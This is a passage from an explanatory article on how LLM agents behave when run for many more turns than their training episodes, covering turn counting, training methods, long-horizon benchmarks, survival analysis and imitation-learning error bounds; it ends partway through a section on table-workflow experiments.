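# How LLM agents perform over many more turns than they were trained on

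## Turns, episodes and the training horizon

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a task by acting on an environment, such as a web browser or a folder of code, instead of answering in a single reply. The model outputs an action, and the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next action. A turn is one such cycle, and an episode is one complete attempt at a task. Developers commonly train agents on episodes of a few turns to a few dozen and then run them for hundreds. Whether behaviour learned in short episodes holds up in long ones is an empirical question that is hard to answer, partly because published work counts turns in several incompatible ways.

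### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out a pattern that most current agents follow, in which the model alternates between written reasoning, actions and observations of the results. In the paper's notation, the agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the list of all observations and actions so far. The model acts as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in that context.

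*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how the context grows during a small coding job in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. At turn 1, the prompt contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions, the name of the working folder and the user's request. The model outputs some reasoning and a tool call with a command that prints README.md. The software runs the command. At turn 2, the prompt is the turn 1 prompt, unchanged, followed by the reasoning, the call and the text of the file.

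Suppose the agent then lists the source folder, opens four files, and tries to insert a diagram into the README. The edit fails because the text it was meant to replace does not match the file. The agent prints the README again and makes the edit correctly, which brings the run to nine turns. The prompt at turn 10 contains all of this, including the failed edit and two copies of the README from before the change, both now out of date. The model has to work out from this history that the diagram is in place, and then either check the result or finish. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call.

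| Prompt at | Contents | Tokens, if the start takes 8,000 and each turn adds 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, request | 8,000 |
| Turn 2 | The same, plus one action and its result | 10,000 |
| Turn 10 | The same, plus nine actions and their results | 26,000 |

A token is a word or a piece of one. The token counts in the table are invented, but they are fairly close to real use. *TraceDance* (2026) collected sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the average session had 23.7 agent turns and ended with about 62,000 tokens of context.

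This arrangement, in which every earlier action and observation stays in the prompt, is full history. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, write the probability of a whole episode $\tau$ on a question $q$ as

$$p(\tau \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \pi(a_i \mid q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, o_{i-1}).$$

Each turn has one factor, which depends on everything before it. The full history cannot exceed the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. At the pace in the table, a window of 131,072 tokens fills shortly after turn 60. Codex avoids this limit through compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter stand-in once the prompt passes a threshold.

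Sources define "turn" differently. In OpenAI's usage, as Bolin explains, a turn runs from the user's message to the final answer and may contain hundreds of tool calls. *TraceDance* separates agent turns from input turns. It reports an average of 7.8 input turns per Claude Code session, about a quarter of which come from the software rather than a person. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts a thought, an action and a result as three separate steps, so 100 of its steps may be only about 33 cycles. Tool calls are also an unreliable unit because a model can issue several at once. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent traffic, reports about 8 steps but 11 tool calls for an average request.

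### How a policy learns from episodes

A training episode needs an end and a score. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), an episode ends when the agent outputs a designated finish action or reaches a maximum number of turns. A verifier then assigns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For a coding task, the verifier typically runs the project's tests.

One way to use episodes is imitation. Researchers collect recordings of good behaviour from people, a stronger model or the model's own successful attempts. Training then raises the probability of each recorded action $a_t$ given the prompt $c_t$ that preceded it, by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ over the recorded turns. Yao and colleagues did this early on, fine-tuning smaller models on 3,000 episodes that had ended in correct answers. Imitation is efficient because it supplies a target at every turn, but the recorded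 prompts mostly show the histories of a competent actor. Once the trained model makes a mistake, it faces a prompt unlike those it learned from. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch as a central challenge for sequential imitation. The mismatch has more chances to occur in a long run.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and learns from their scores. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, give a coding agent a reward of 1 if its patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and their baseline draws eight attempts per task. If two of the eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each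 failing attempt 0.25 below it. Training then makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The update is calculated only over tokens the model produced, not tool outputs.

Researchers often use the two methods in sequence. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tunes a research agent on selected successful episodes, to teach it the required way of working, and then applies reinforcement learning. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly finds that a few demonstrations speed up learning, but that reinforcement learning is still essential for generalization.

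### Why training episodes are short

Tang and colleagues cap their training episodes at 60 turns and 65,536 tokens. The search agent in *VSearcher* (2026) gets at most 30 tool calls, about 30,000 tokens and two and a half hours.

The most obvious reason is the amount of computing that training requires. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts (16,928 over the full schedule of the GRPO baseline just described), and long attempts tie up a disproportionate amount of hardware. *WAR* (2026), a paper on speeding up such training, identifies two bottlenecks. The memory that holds the model's intermediate results grows with the prompt and can reach tens of gigabytes for one request. When every attempt in a batch must finish before the next update, a few very long ones also leave the other processors idle.

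The context window sets another limit. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) estimates that a typical window of 32,000 tokens holds only 10 to 15 turns of web search, because search results are long. An episode that hits the limit may end before the agent answers, and *LexiHorizon* (2026) notes that the policy then receives no final feedback. *VSearcher* uses over-limit attempts only to compute the comparison within the group, so the actions in those attempts never update the policy directly. This is a sensible precaution against noisy data, but it gives the agent little practice at the late turns of a long run.

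The reward is the third constraint. A single 0 or 1 at the end has to guide every decision in the episode, and basic GRPO applies the same number to all of them. In an example from Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it. *TRACE* (2026) notes that the final reward does not identify which turns made the answer more or less likely. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Bigger machines and larger context windows ease the first two constraints but not this one, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, observes that the signal per step gets sparser and noisier as episodes lengthen.

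### The training horizon and turn extrapolation

The training horizon is the number of turns in the episodes a policy was trained on. Turn extrapolation means running the policy for more turns than that.

A reported training horizon may be a cap on turns, the average number taken, or the number the training tasks required, and these can differ widely. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, a 2026 comparison of methods for training search agents, set a budget of 32 turns but reports an average of about 8 search turns for two of the methods and only 4 for two others. Describing these agents as "trained at 32 turns" would therefore be misleading about how many turns they usually took. Nie and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the horizon as the number of operations a task requires, and train separate models at 4, 8 and 16.

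Tang and colleagues allow their agent 150 turns and 131,072 tokens at test time, against 60 turns and half as many tokens in training. The shorter limit keeps training costs down, and the longer one gives the agent room to read, verify and submit. Turn extrapolation occurs only in test episodes that run past 60 turns, so an episode that finishes at turn 40 is still within the training limit. The test setup also raises the limits on turns and prompt length together. If an agent keeps its full history, taking more turns almost inevitably lengthens the prompt, but an agent that discards old history can take many more turns while its prompt stays the same size.

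### Budget, required turns and used turns

Three counts describe the length of a run. The turn budget is the maximum number of turns the agent may take. The required turns are the fewest needed to complete the task. The used turns are the number the agent takes.

An episode's length depends on whether one counts the calls the task requires, the calls allowed or the calls made. In one of the test conditions of Nie and colleagues, the task is a chain of 16 operations on tables, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. Each operation takes one tool call, and the budget is 32 calls. A 27-billion-parameter model without training on these workflows used 22.8 calls on average. The extra calls were rejected ones, which count against the budget but leave the tables unchanged.

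Some benchmarks base the budget on the task. *DetourBench* (2026) computes the exact minimum number of actions and multiplies it by 1.5, so an agent gets 18 actions for a task that needs at least 12. In other work, the budget is far larger than what the agent typically uses. Chen and colleagues let their research agent take up to 2,048 turns, and it used 80.1 on average. For open questions on the web, nobody knows how many turns are required.

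Used turns can also overstate how much long-horizon work a run involves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. It also describes an agent in a simulated company that needed a colleague's answer, sent its question to the wrong person, and spent the remaining 81 of its 98 turns reporting that it was still waiting.

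"A 256-turn run" can refer to the turns the agent was allowed, the turns it used, or the turns the task required. An agent allowed 256 turns may have finished at turn 20. One that used all 256 may have solved a long task or taken more turns than necessary on a short one. Success shows that the agent sustained useful work for 256 turns only if the task required that many. The number required also depends on the tools, since one command that edits ten files replaces ten separate edits.

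### What grows with each turn

Each added turn is another decision the agent has to get right, and small error rates compound. If the prompt includes the full history, each turn also makes it longer. At the rate in the README example, the prompt would reach 518,000 tokens by turn 256, most of it about matters settled many turns earlier.

The number of things the agent has to track also tends to rise, though not in proportion to the amount of text, since a task could produce a lot of text about one object or a little about fifty. The agent may have to track which files have changed, which pages are irrelevant and which subtasks are finished. In the table workflows, the agent always chooses between two candidate operations, but each completed operation adds a table, so a prompt that shows every table contains more of them at the sixteenth choice than at the fourth.

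Finally, an agent can stop too early or get stuck in a loop at any turn. If an agent had a constant 1% chance per turn of wrongly declaring the task finished, only about one run in thirteen would reach turn 256, even if every other decision were perfect. Loops instead add turns without progress.

In an ordinary run with full history, these quantities rise together, so any of them could explain a drop in success at turn 200. The later sections consider their effects separately.

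## How tests of long runs are built and what they measure

Researchers lengthen an agent's run in four main ways. They can make the task require more turns, join several tasks into one episode, allow more turns on an unchanged task, or start the agent partway through from a correct state. Two tests of "success at 200 turns" may therefore have little in common.

### Repeating the same operation for longer

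In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) built three small games whose length they could set exactly. In ListWorld, the agent receives a list and a shorter target list, and removes the surplus elements one at a time, from left to right. Each removal shifts the positions of everything after it, so the agent has to keep track of the current list. The rule and the command stay the same at every length, and only the number of removals changes. The turn budget grows with the number of actions an optimal player would need, so that agents do not fail long games simply because the budget is too small.

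The open Qwen3 models did well on short games and much worse on long ones. A longer game brings more chances to err, a longer history and more changes to track, and the drop in success does not show which of these matters. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore helped the models with one difficulty at a time. Their software had access to the full state of the game, so it could add the best next move or the current state to the prompt, or replace the history with the current state. Help with planning, in the form of the best next move, made a similar difference at every model size. Replacing the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion, so the history was of some use to the larger models.

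A lengthened task can also be harder from its first step, for example because it comes with more input. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested for this with chains of arithmetic in which each value depends on the one before ($x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$). Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48.

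Most of the gap came from the longer lists of coefficients in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the lists accounted for about half of the gap. The models wrote out each chain in a single reply, so the experiment tests steps rather than turns. In any test of this kind, though, success may fall because there are more steps, because each step has become harder, or both.

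### Joining tasks into one episode

Joining existing tasks takes less work than designing longer ones, and it lets researchers vary the number of tasks while keeping the tasks themselves the same. The score has to be compared with a baseline, because an agent that solves each of five unrelated tasks 80% of the time will solve all five only about 33% of the time, even if joining them does no harm. A score well below 33% shows that joining the tasks hurts performance, but the cause could be the longer history, confusion between goals, or changes that one task makes to the environment of the next.

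In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark, the joined tasks build on one another. Schmid's *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes one example with eight rounds, in which a user asks for a software build tool and then makes further requests. After each round, the tests cover the earlier requirements as well as the new one. The agent keeps working on its own code, so a failure in round 6 may result from a poor choice in round 2.

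### Raising the turn budget

A budget sweep keeps the tasks and the agent fixed and varies the maximum number of turns. *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control devices, took runs that had hit the turn limit, extended them to as many as 50 turns, and compared success at different cutoffs. Most models gained little after turn 20. Raising the limit from 20 to 50 turns added 0.13 percentage points to each GPT model's success rate, 3.1 to DeepSeek's and 14.7 to Gemini's.

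The benchmark also compared two ways of scoring the same runs at turn 10. Stopping every agent there and checking the outcome gave success rates 19.0 to 44.8 percentage points higher than counting only the runs that the agents had ended themselves. This means the agents had often done enough to succeed by then but kept going.

*Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar rise and plateau on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. A plateau can mean that the agent can't solve the remaining tasks however many turns it gets, or that it gives up or repeats itself instead of making good use of the extra turns. Reporting how many turns the agent used, along with its success, helps distinguish these explanations.

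Some sweeps change more than the number of turns. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained an agent at a moderate budget, then raised both the turn limit and the context length for testing, so its gains on the hardest tasks may come partly from each. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) varies the number of attempts $K$ as well as the turn budget $T$, and writes the resulting measure as Pass@(K,T). Budgets also differ widely between studies. Chen and colleagues raised theirs from 32 turns to 2,048, while *UltraHorizon* (2025) tested models both with a fixed number of steps and with no step limit.

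### Restarting from a correct state

A restart probe starts the agent from a correct state late in a long task, so the remaining work is the same as in the full run and only the history differs. In *EvoCode-Bench*, 57.0% of failures occurred in rounds that were solvable from a reference solution to the earlier rounds, and the share rose above 80% in the deeper rounds. Most failures in the benchmark therefore came from the state of the agent's own code, not the difficulty of the new request. Zhao similarly found in the arithmetic chains that when the model was given the true value at step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short chain.

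A restart usually removes both the agent's faulty work and its long history, so either could explain the improvement. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis, made a narrower change. It reset the code environment once during a run and scored only the turns after the reset. This raised scores on tasks where the uninterrupted run had gone badly and lowered them where it had gone well. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because tasks selected for an unusually poor run tend to go better on any second attempt.

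Other tests start the agent after something has already gone wrong. *SecondChance* (2026) restores the environment and the visible history to the moment just after an error, to see whether the agent recovers. Nie and colleagues inserted the same rejected call after the same four correct actions and left each agent the same number of turns.

### Turn accuracy, task success and horizon length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, who had models keep a running sum over many turns, distinguish accuracy on single turns from accuracy on the whole task. Suppose there are $N$ runs. Let $c_{i,t}$ be 1 if run $i$ handles turn $t$ correctly given the state it was in, even if that state was already wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let $y_i$ be 1 if run $i$ ends in a verified correct result. Then

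$$\text{turn accuracy at } t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i,t}, \qquad \text{task success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

Sinha and colleagues use a stricter measure of task success that counts a run only if it contains no mistakes. A run therefore fails even if the agent repairs its error and completes the task.

The horizon length $H_s$ is the first task length at which success drops below a threshold $s$, commonly 50%. If every turn succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, success over $n$ turns is $p^n$ and

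$$H_s = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil.$$

$H_{0.5}$ is 69 turns at 99% turn accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The evaluation organisation METR uses a similar measure, the time horizon, which is based on how long a human would need for the task instead of the number of turns.

Turn accuracy can be fairly high even when task success is close to zero. In some of the longest *LUMINA* games, more than 60% of the models' moves were optimal, yet the models almost never succeeded. At 60% accuracy per turn, an agent would get ten turns in a row right only about 0.6% of the time, and in ListWorld a single wrong removal is enough to lose the game.

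### Survival curves

A survival curve shows what share of runs are still free of some event, such as a first error, after each turn. If $T$ is the turn at which the event happens, then

$$S(t) = \Pr(T > t), \qquad h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t), \qquad S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr).$$

The hazard $h(t)$ is the risk that an event happens at turn $t$ in a run that has reached that turn without it. A run is censored if it reaches the turn limit before the event happens. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate handles censored runs by replacing $h(u)$ with $d_u/n_u$, the number of events at turn $u$ divided by the number of runs still under observation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to the turn at which agents end their own run, with a limit of 20 turns.

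An agent can last to the end of a test and still fail the task. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) ends an interactive story once the agent contradicts what the story has committed it to. The strongest model, GPT-5.2, had a survival rate of 42% after 20 turns. Across all models, only 3.5% of runs reached turn 100 without an explicit conflict, and most of those failed to fulfil every commitment.

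The recorded turn of failure can also come long after the turn that caused it. Wang, Wen and colleagues used an LLM to find the original fault in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. A survival curve based on symptoms would therefore show failures much later than the faults that caused them.

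The average hazard can also fall from turn to turn without any agent becoming more reliable. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per turn and the other half a constant 10%. The average hazard is 5.5% at turn 1 but only about 1.1% at turn 50, because few of the riskier runs are left. Zhao proves a general version for curves of the kind METR fits. If such a curve is shallow enough, a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards can reproduce it exactly, so it cannot show that agents become safer as a task goes on.

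### A sweep up to 256 turns

No standard test seems to have a fixed length of 256 turns. The number makes most sense as one point in a sweep that doubles the length each time. The table gives invented results for one agent, first on a single set of tasks with different budgets, then on tasks that require the stated number of turns.

| Turns | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success when this is the budget | 41% | 58% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
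| Average turns used under that budget | 14 | 21 | 28 | 31 | 33 |
| Success when the task requires this many | 85% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% |

With a budget of 256 turns, the agent solves 67% of the tasks, the same share as with 128. But it uses only 33 turns on average, so the result is very little evidence of how it behaves at turn 200. If success had fallen as the budget rose, the extra turns would probably have done damage, for instance because the agent went on to undo finished work.

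A task that requires 256 turns is far longer than the agent can complete reliably. The agent's 50% horizon length, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is between 64 and 128 turns.

Doubling the length is also a simple way to check whether errors come at a steady rate. If they do, success at twice the length should be the square of success at the original length. Here 85% squared is 72%, 73% squared is 53%, and so on down the row, which fits a constant error rate of 1% per turn. If success at 256 turns had been 2% instead of 8%, errors would have been more frequent than a steady rate predicts, either because late turns go worse or because the longer tasks are harder throughout. Success above the square would also be ambiguous, since it could come from errors becoming less frequent or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

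Running each task twice helps with the mixture problem. If a task has its own constant hazard $\lambda$, the chance that two independent runs of $n$ turns both succeed is $(e^{-\lambda n})^2 = e^{-2\lambda n}$, the same as the chance that one run of $2n$ turns succeeds. So the share of 64-turn tasks that the agent solves in both runs should match its single-run success rate at 128 turns. Zhao derives a general form of this comparison, in which a higher share of double successes suggests that the hazard rises during the task. The comparison assumes that long tasks are no harder per turn than short ones, which was not true in the arithmetic experiment.

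### The HORIZON benchmark

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to use one method to lengthen tasks across very different kinds of work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, starts from the intrinsic horizon $H^*$, the number of single actions a task requires. For instance, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site has an $H^*$ of 8.

The benchmark raises $H^*$ through an extension level $s$. Depth extension inserts steps that even an optimal agent could not skip, such as setting a file to read-only and verifying this before making it writable. Breadth extension joins $s$ separate tasks, which gives

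$$H^*(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s),$$

where $\varepsilon(s)$ covers any extra work of coordination, such as checking that stacking one object has not knocked over another. The levels in the table come from HORIZON's project page.

| Domain | Source of the starting tasks | Extension | Levels | Success over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | WebArena, a set of simulated websites | Breadth | 1–4 | 24.1% of 767 runs |
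| Operating system | AgentBench, command-line tasks | Depth | 1–8 | 40.3% of 2,146 runs |
| Database | MAC-SQL, questions answered with database queries | Depth | 1–8 | 36.9% of 84 runs |
| Robot arms | Isaac Sim, a physics simulator | Breadth | 1–5 | 42.2% of 135 runs |

The tests used GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, which are now much less capable than the best models. In every domain, success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed at very small $s$, while success on operating-system and database tasks stayed moderate until later levels. As the robot-arm tasks got longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and then 7.4%, and Claude-4-Sonnet's fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and then 3.7%. If each task at the second length were two independent tasks of the shortest length, GPT-5-mini should have succeeded on about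 86% of them. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe the break as a region that depends on the model and the domain, rather than a universal breaking point.

These results are weaker evidence about long runs than they first appear. In the robot tests, the model writes the whole plan in one reply and the simulator executes it, so the model never sees the result of one action before choosing the next. One published web run ended at a limit of 60 steps. If that limit stayed the same as the tasks grew, some failures at higher levels may have occurred because the model ran out of turns. The web and operating-system tasks were ones that GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a baseline run, and a few of those successes may have been lucky. The curves plot success against $s$, and the same $s$ can correspond to quite different numbers of turns in different domains.

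The benchmark sorts failures into seven categories:

- Environment: a page, system or simulator changes or misbehaves, or the agent fails to notice a change.
- Instruction: the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- False assumption: the agent acts on something it has not checked.
- Planning error: the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- Catastrophic forgetting: the agent ignores an earlier constraint that is still in its prompt.
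- History error accumulation: the agent keeps building on an earlier mistake.
- Memory limitation: information the agent needs has dropped out of the prompt or got lost in a summary.

Wang, Bai and colleagues consider the last three mainly problems of long tasks. They had an LLM judge classify the failed runs and compared its labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures reached a $\kappa$ of 0.61. The judge and one human annotator reached 0.84, also on 40 failures. The judge's higher agreement is encouraging but may partly reflect how that annotator applied the categories. Forty cases are also very few for seven categories, some of them rare.

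Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude-4-Sonnet's. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% and 2.2%, respectively. History error accumulation accounted for only 0.1% of operating-system failures and none elsewhere. The method may explain this low count, because the judge must name a single primary cause and can label a bad plan that resulted from an earlier mistake as a planning error. The paper concludes that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. However, its main tallies are by domain and model, not by extension level, so they do not show that shift directly.

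### Frontier models in runs of hundreds of turns

Current models run for hundreds of turns. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026) tested 17 frontier models on command-line tasks with the same agent software. The average run took 88.9 minutes, 239 "episodes" (evidently single cycles of the agent loop) and 9.8 million tokens, or about 41,000 tokens per turn. Partial credit for subtasks showed that many runs made real progress before running out of time. Agents that chose to stop early had often failed to check their work properly. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026) suggests using repeated checkpoints to see whether progress continues, stalls or is lost.

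Agents that take more turns do not necessarily succeed more often. In *SaaSBench* (2026), agents build complete business applications. MiniMax M2.7 averaged 279 steps and succeeded on 6.78% of tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 159 steps and succeeded on 8.36%, and GPT-5.4 averaged 36 steps and succeeded on 7.44%. These figures date from May 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

These runs involved turn extrapolation only if they were longer than the episodes the models were trained on. Research groups that train their own agents often disclose the length of those episodes. *Long-MDR* (2026), for example, raised the training limit for its research agent in stages to 75 turns. Developers of commercial frontier models seem to publish such figures rarely. Without them, a 239-turn run shows only that a model can keep working for that long, because it may have trained on episodes at least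 that long.

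## Policies trained on short tasks and tested on longer ones

In a long run, a policy trained on short episodes can reach states that no training example contains. Its own mistakes can lead to such states, but a long task can also contain them even if the agent does everything right. For example, a project with forty changed files looks different from one with three. Imitation learning theory deals mostly with the mistakes, while an experiment by Nie and colleagues shows how much the unfamiliar states on the correct path can matter.

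### How the cost of errors grows with length

Suppose a policy $\pi$ imitates an expert $\pi^*$ and, on states that the expert visits, picks a different action with probability $\epsilon$. Each turn costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost over $T$ turns. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of imitation can grow with the square of $T$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

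$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound has one factor of $T$ because the first mistake can happen on any turn, and another because that mistake can spoil all the turns after it. This is possible because $\epsilon$ does not limit the error rate in the unfamiliar states that follow a mistake. The bound is tight, meaning that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

The limit is much lower if $\epsilon$ is the error rate on states that the policy itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

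$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

If the expert can recover within a few turns, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the agent has deleted the only copy of a file, even an expert may be unable to recover, so $u$ can approach the number of turns left and the extra cost can again grow in proportion to $T^2$.

| Limit on extra cost, at a 0.1% error rate | 16 turns | 256 turns | Growth |
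|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate holds on the expert's states ($T^2\epsilon$) | 0.26 | 65.5 | 256-fold |
| Error rate holds on the policy's own states, $u = 1$ | 0.016 | 0.26 | 16-fold |
| Error rate holds on the policy's own states, $u = 5$ | 0.08 | 1.3 | 16-fold |

These are upper limits, so the actual loss can be smaller. If the first mistake spoils that turn and every later one, a 0.1% error rate spoils an average of 0.14 turns in a 16-turn run and 30 turns in a 256-turn run, about half the quadratic limit for each. At a 0.4% error rate, the quadratic limit for a 256-turn run is about 256 turns, which is the most the run can lose.

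Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get a low error rate on the states the policy itself reaches. The algorithm runs the current policy, has the expert label every state it reached with the right action, adds these labeled states to the training data and retrains the policy.

Imitation can avoid quadratic growth even without such an expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. They assume that the class of policies being considered includes the expert's. If the expert is also deterministic and the same policy is used at every turn, the gap between the learned policy's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with $T$ for a given number of demonstrations. If the total reward also has a fixed range, such as 0 or 1 for the whole task, the gap need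 not grow at all. For experts that choose partly at random, as LLM teachers usually do, quadratic growth can still occur in the worst case.

### Training that stops before the task does

All of these results assume demonstrations as long as the test episodes, which seriously limits how far they apply to turn extrapolation. A policy that has seen only the first 16 turns of expert behaviour may have an error rate of 0.1% on those turns and a far higher one at turn 100, and this increase could not be detected from its training data.

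Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, derive a bound for this case. Let $L_T$ be the expected imitation loss over all $T$ of the teacher's decisions, and let $\hat\pi_H$ be the policy that best fits the first $H$ decisions of $N$ teacher episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_T(\hat\pi_H) \le L_T(\pi^*_T) + B(H) + E(H,N), \qquad E(H,N) = M\,\Gamma\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\Bigl(\log\tfrac{2}{\delta} + \mathcal{C}(H)\Bigr)},$$

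where $\pi^*_T$ is the best available policy for the full length. The term $B(H)$ is the worst excess loss that a policy can have over the full episode while being as good as possible on the first $H$ decisions. The term $E(H,N)$ is the error that comes from having only $N$ examples. In it, $M$ is the largest possible loss, $\mathcal{C}(H)$ measures how complex the behaviour to be learned is, and $\Gamma$ limits how much a small error on the first part can grow over the whole.

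More demonstrations reduce $E(H,N)$ but do not change $B(H)$, so even a million 16-turn demonstrations could leave behaviour at turn 100 undetermined. The bound covers only the teacher's histories, so any harm from the agent's own mistakes is additional.

Dang and colleagues also trained four versions of Qwen3-8B on about 59,400 recordings of command-line work, cut off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The models made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and succeeded in 78, 97, 111 and 110 attempts respectively. Shorter cutoffs clearly hurt performance, but going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens added no successes and raised training time from 35 to 51 hours. Dang and colleagues suggest that late turns are more varied and so harder to learn from limited examples. Successful runs of the 12,000-token model averaged only about 11 turns,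 so the experiment is weak evidence about runs of hundreds of turns.

Short training can be enough when each stretch of a long task looks like a short task. Myers and Ji (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study this for policies that act to reach a stated goal. They link success on distant goals to "planning invariance", meaning the policy picks the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the route to it. They prove that such policies can exist under certain assumptions. Experiments are needed to show whether an LLM agent behaves this way.

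### Evidence of drift in coding agents

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far trained agents' runs diverge from those of their teacher model. They took models with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on recorded runs of the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and collected 50 runs per model on ten programming problems. They used an embedding model to convert the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and computed a statistical distance between the trained models' histories and the teacher's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. The distance between different samples of the teacher's runs stayed low, so longer histories alone do not explain the trend.

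Unfamiliar histories are not necessarily harmful, however, because a student could solve the problem in its own way. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* provides more direct evidence by changing the training states. Its training runs mix turns by the student with turns by the teacher, and the teacher supplies the target action at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, this raised success from 22.9% with plain imitation to 27.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 23.4% to 29.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

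The smaller model's divergence from the teacher, measured on the student's own histories, fell from 0.27 to 0.10 during plain imitation, then rose to about 0.126. With mixed runs, it stayed near 0.10. Part of plain imitation's failure therefore seems to come from states the student itself creates. The experiment did not lengthen the tasks, so it does not directly measure performance over more turns than the student was trained on.

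From the start, reinforcement learning trains a policy on states that the policy itself reaches. *Explore More, Drift Less* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way and then given a larger budget reached 86.9% success on AppWorld's standard test set, but the tasks did not get longer.

### Training on 4 actions and testing on 16

Nie and colleagues did lengthen the task, under conditions that rule out many other explanations. In their table workflows, the software writes a new prompt at every turn, containing the current tables, the number of calls left, any error from the last call, and two candidate operations with all their details filled in. The agent must choose the one that can be carried out now and write its tool call, while tools do all the calculation.

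The agent therefore needs no memory of earlier turns. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its earlier errors are in the prompt, can also have little effect, because the prompt contains at most the latest error message.

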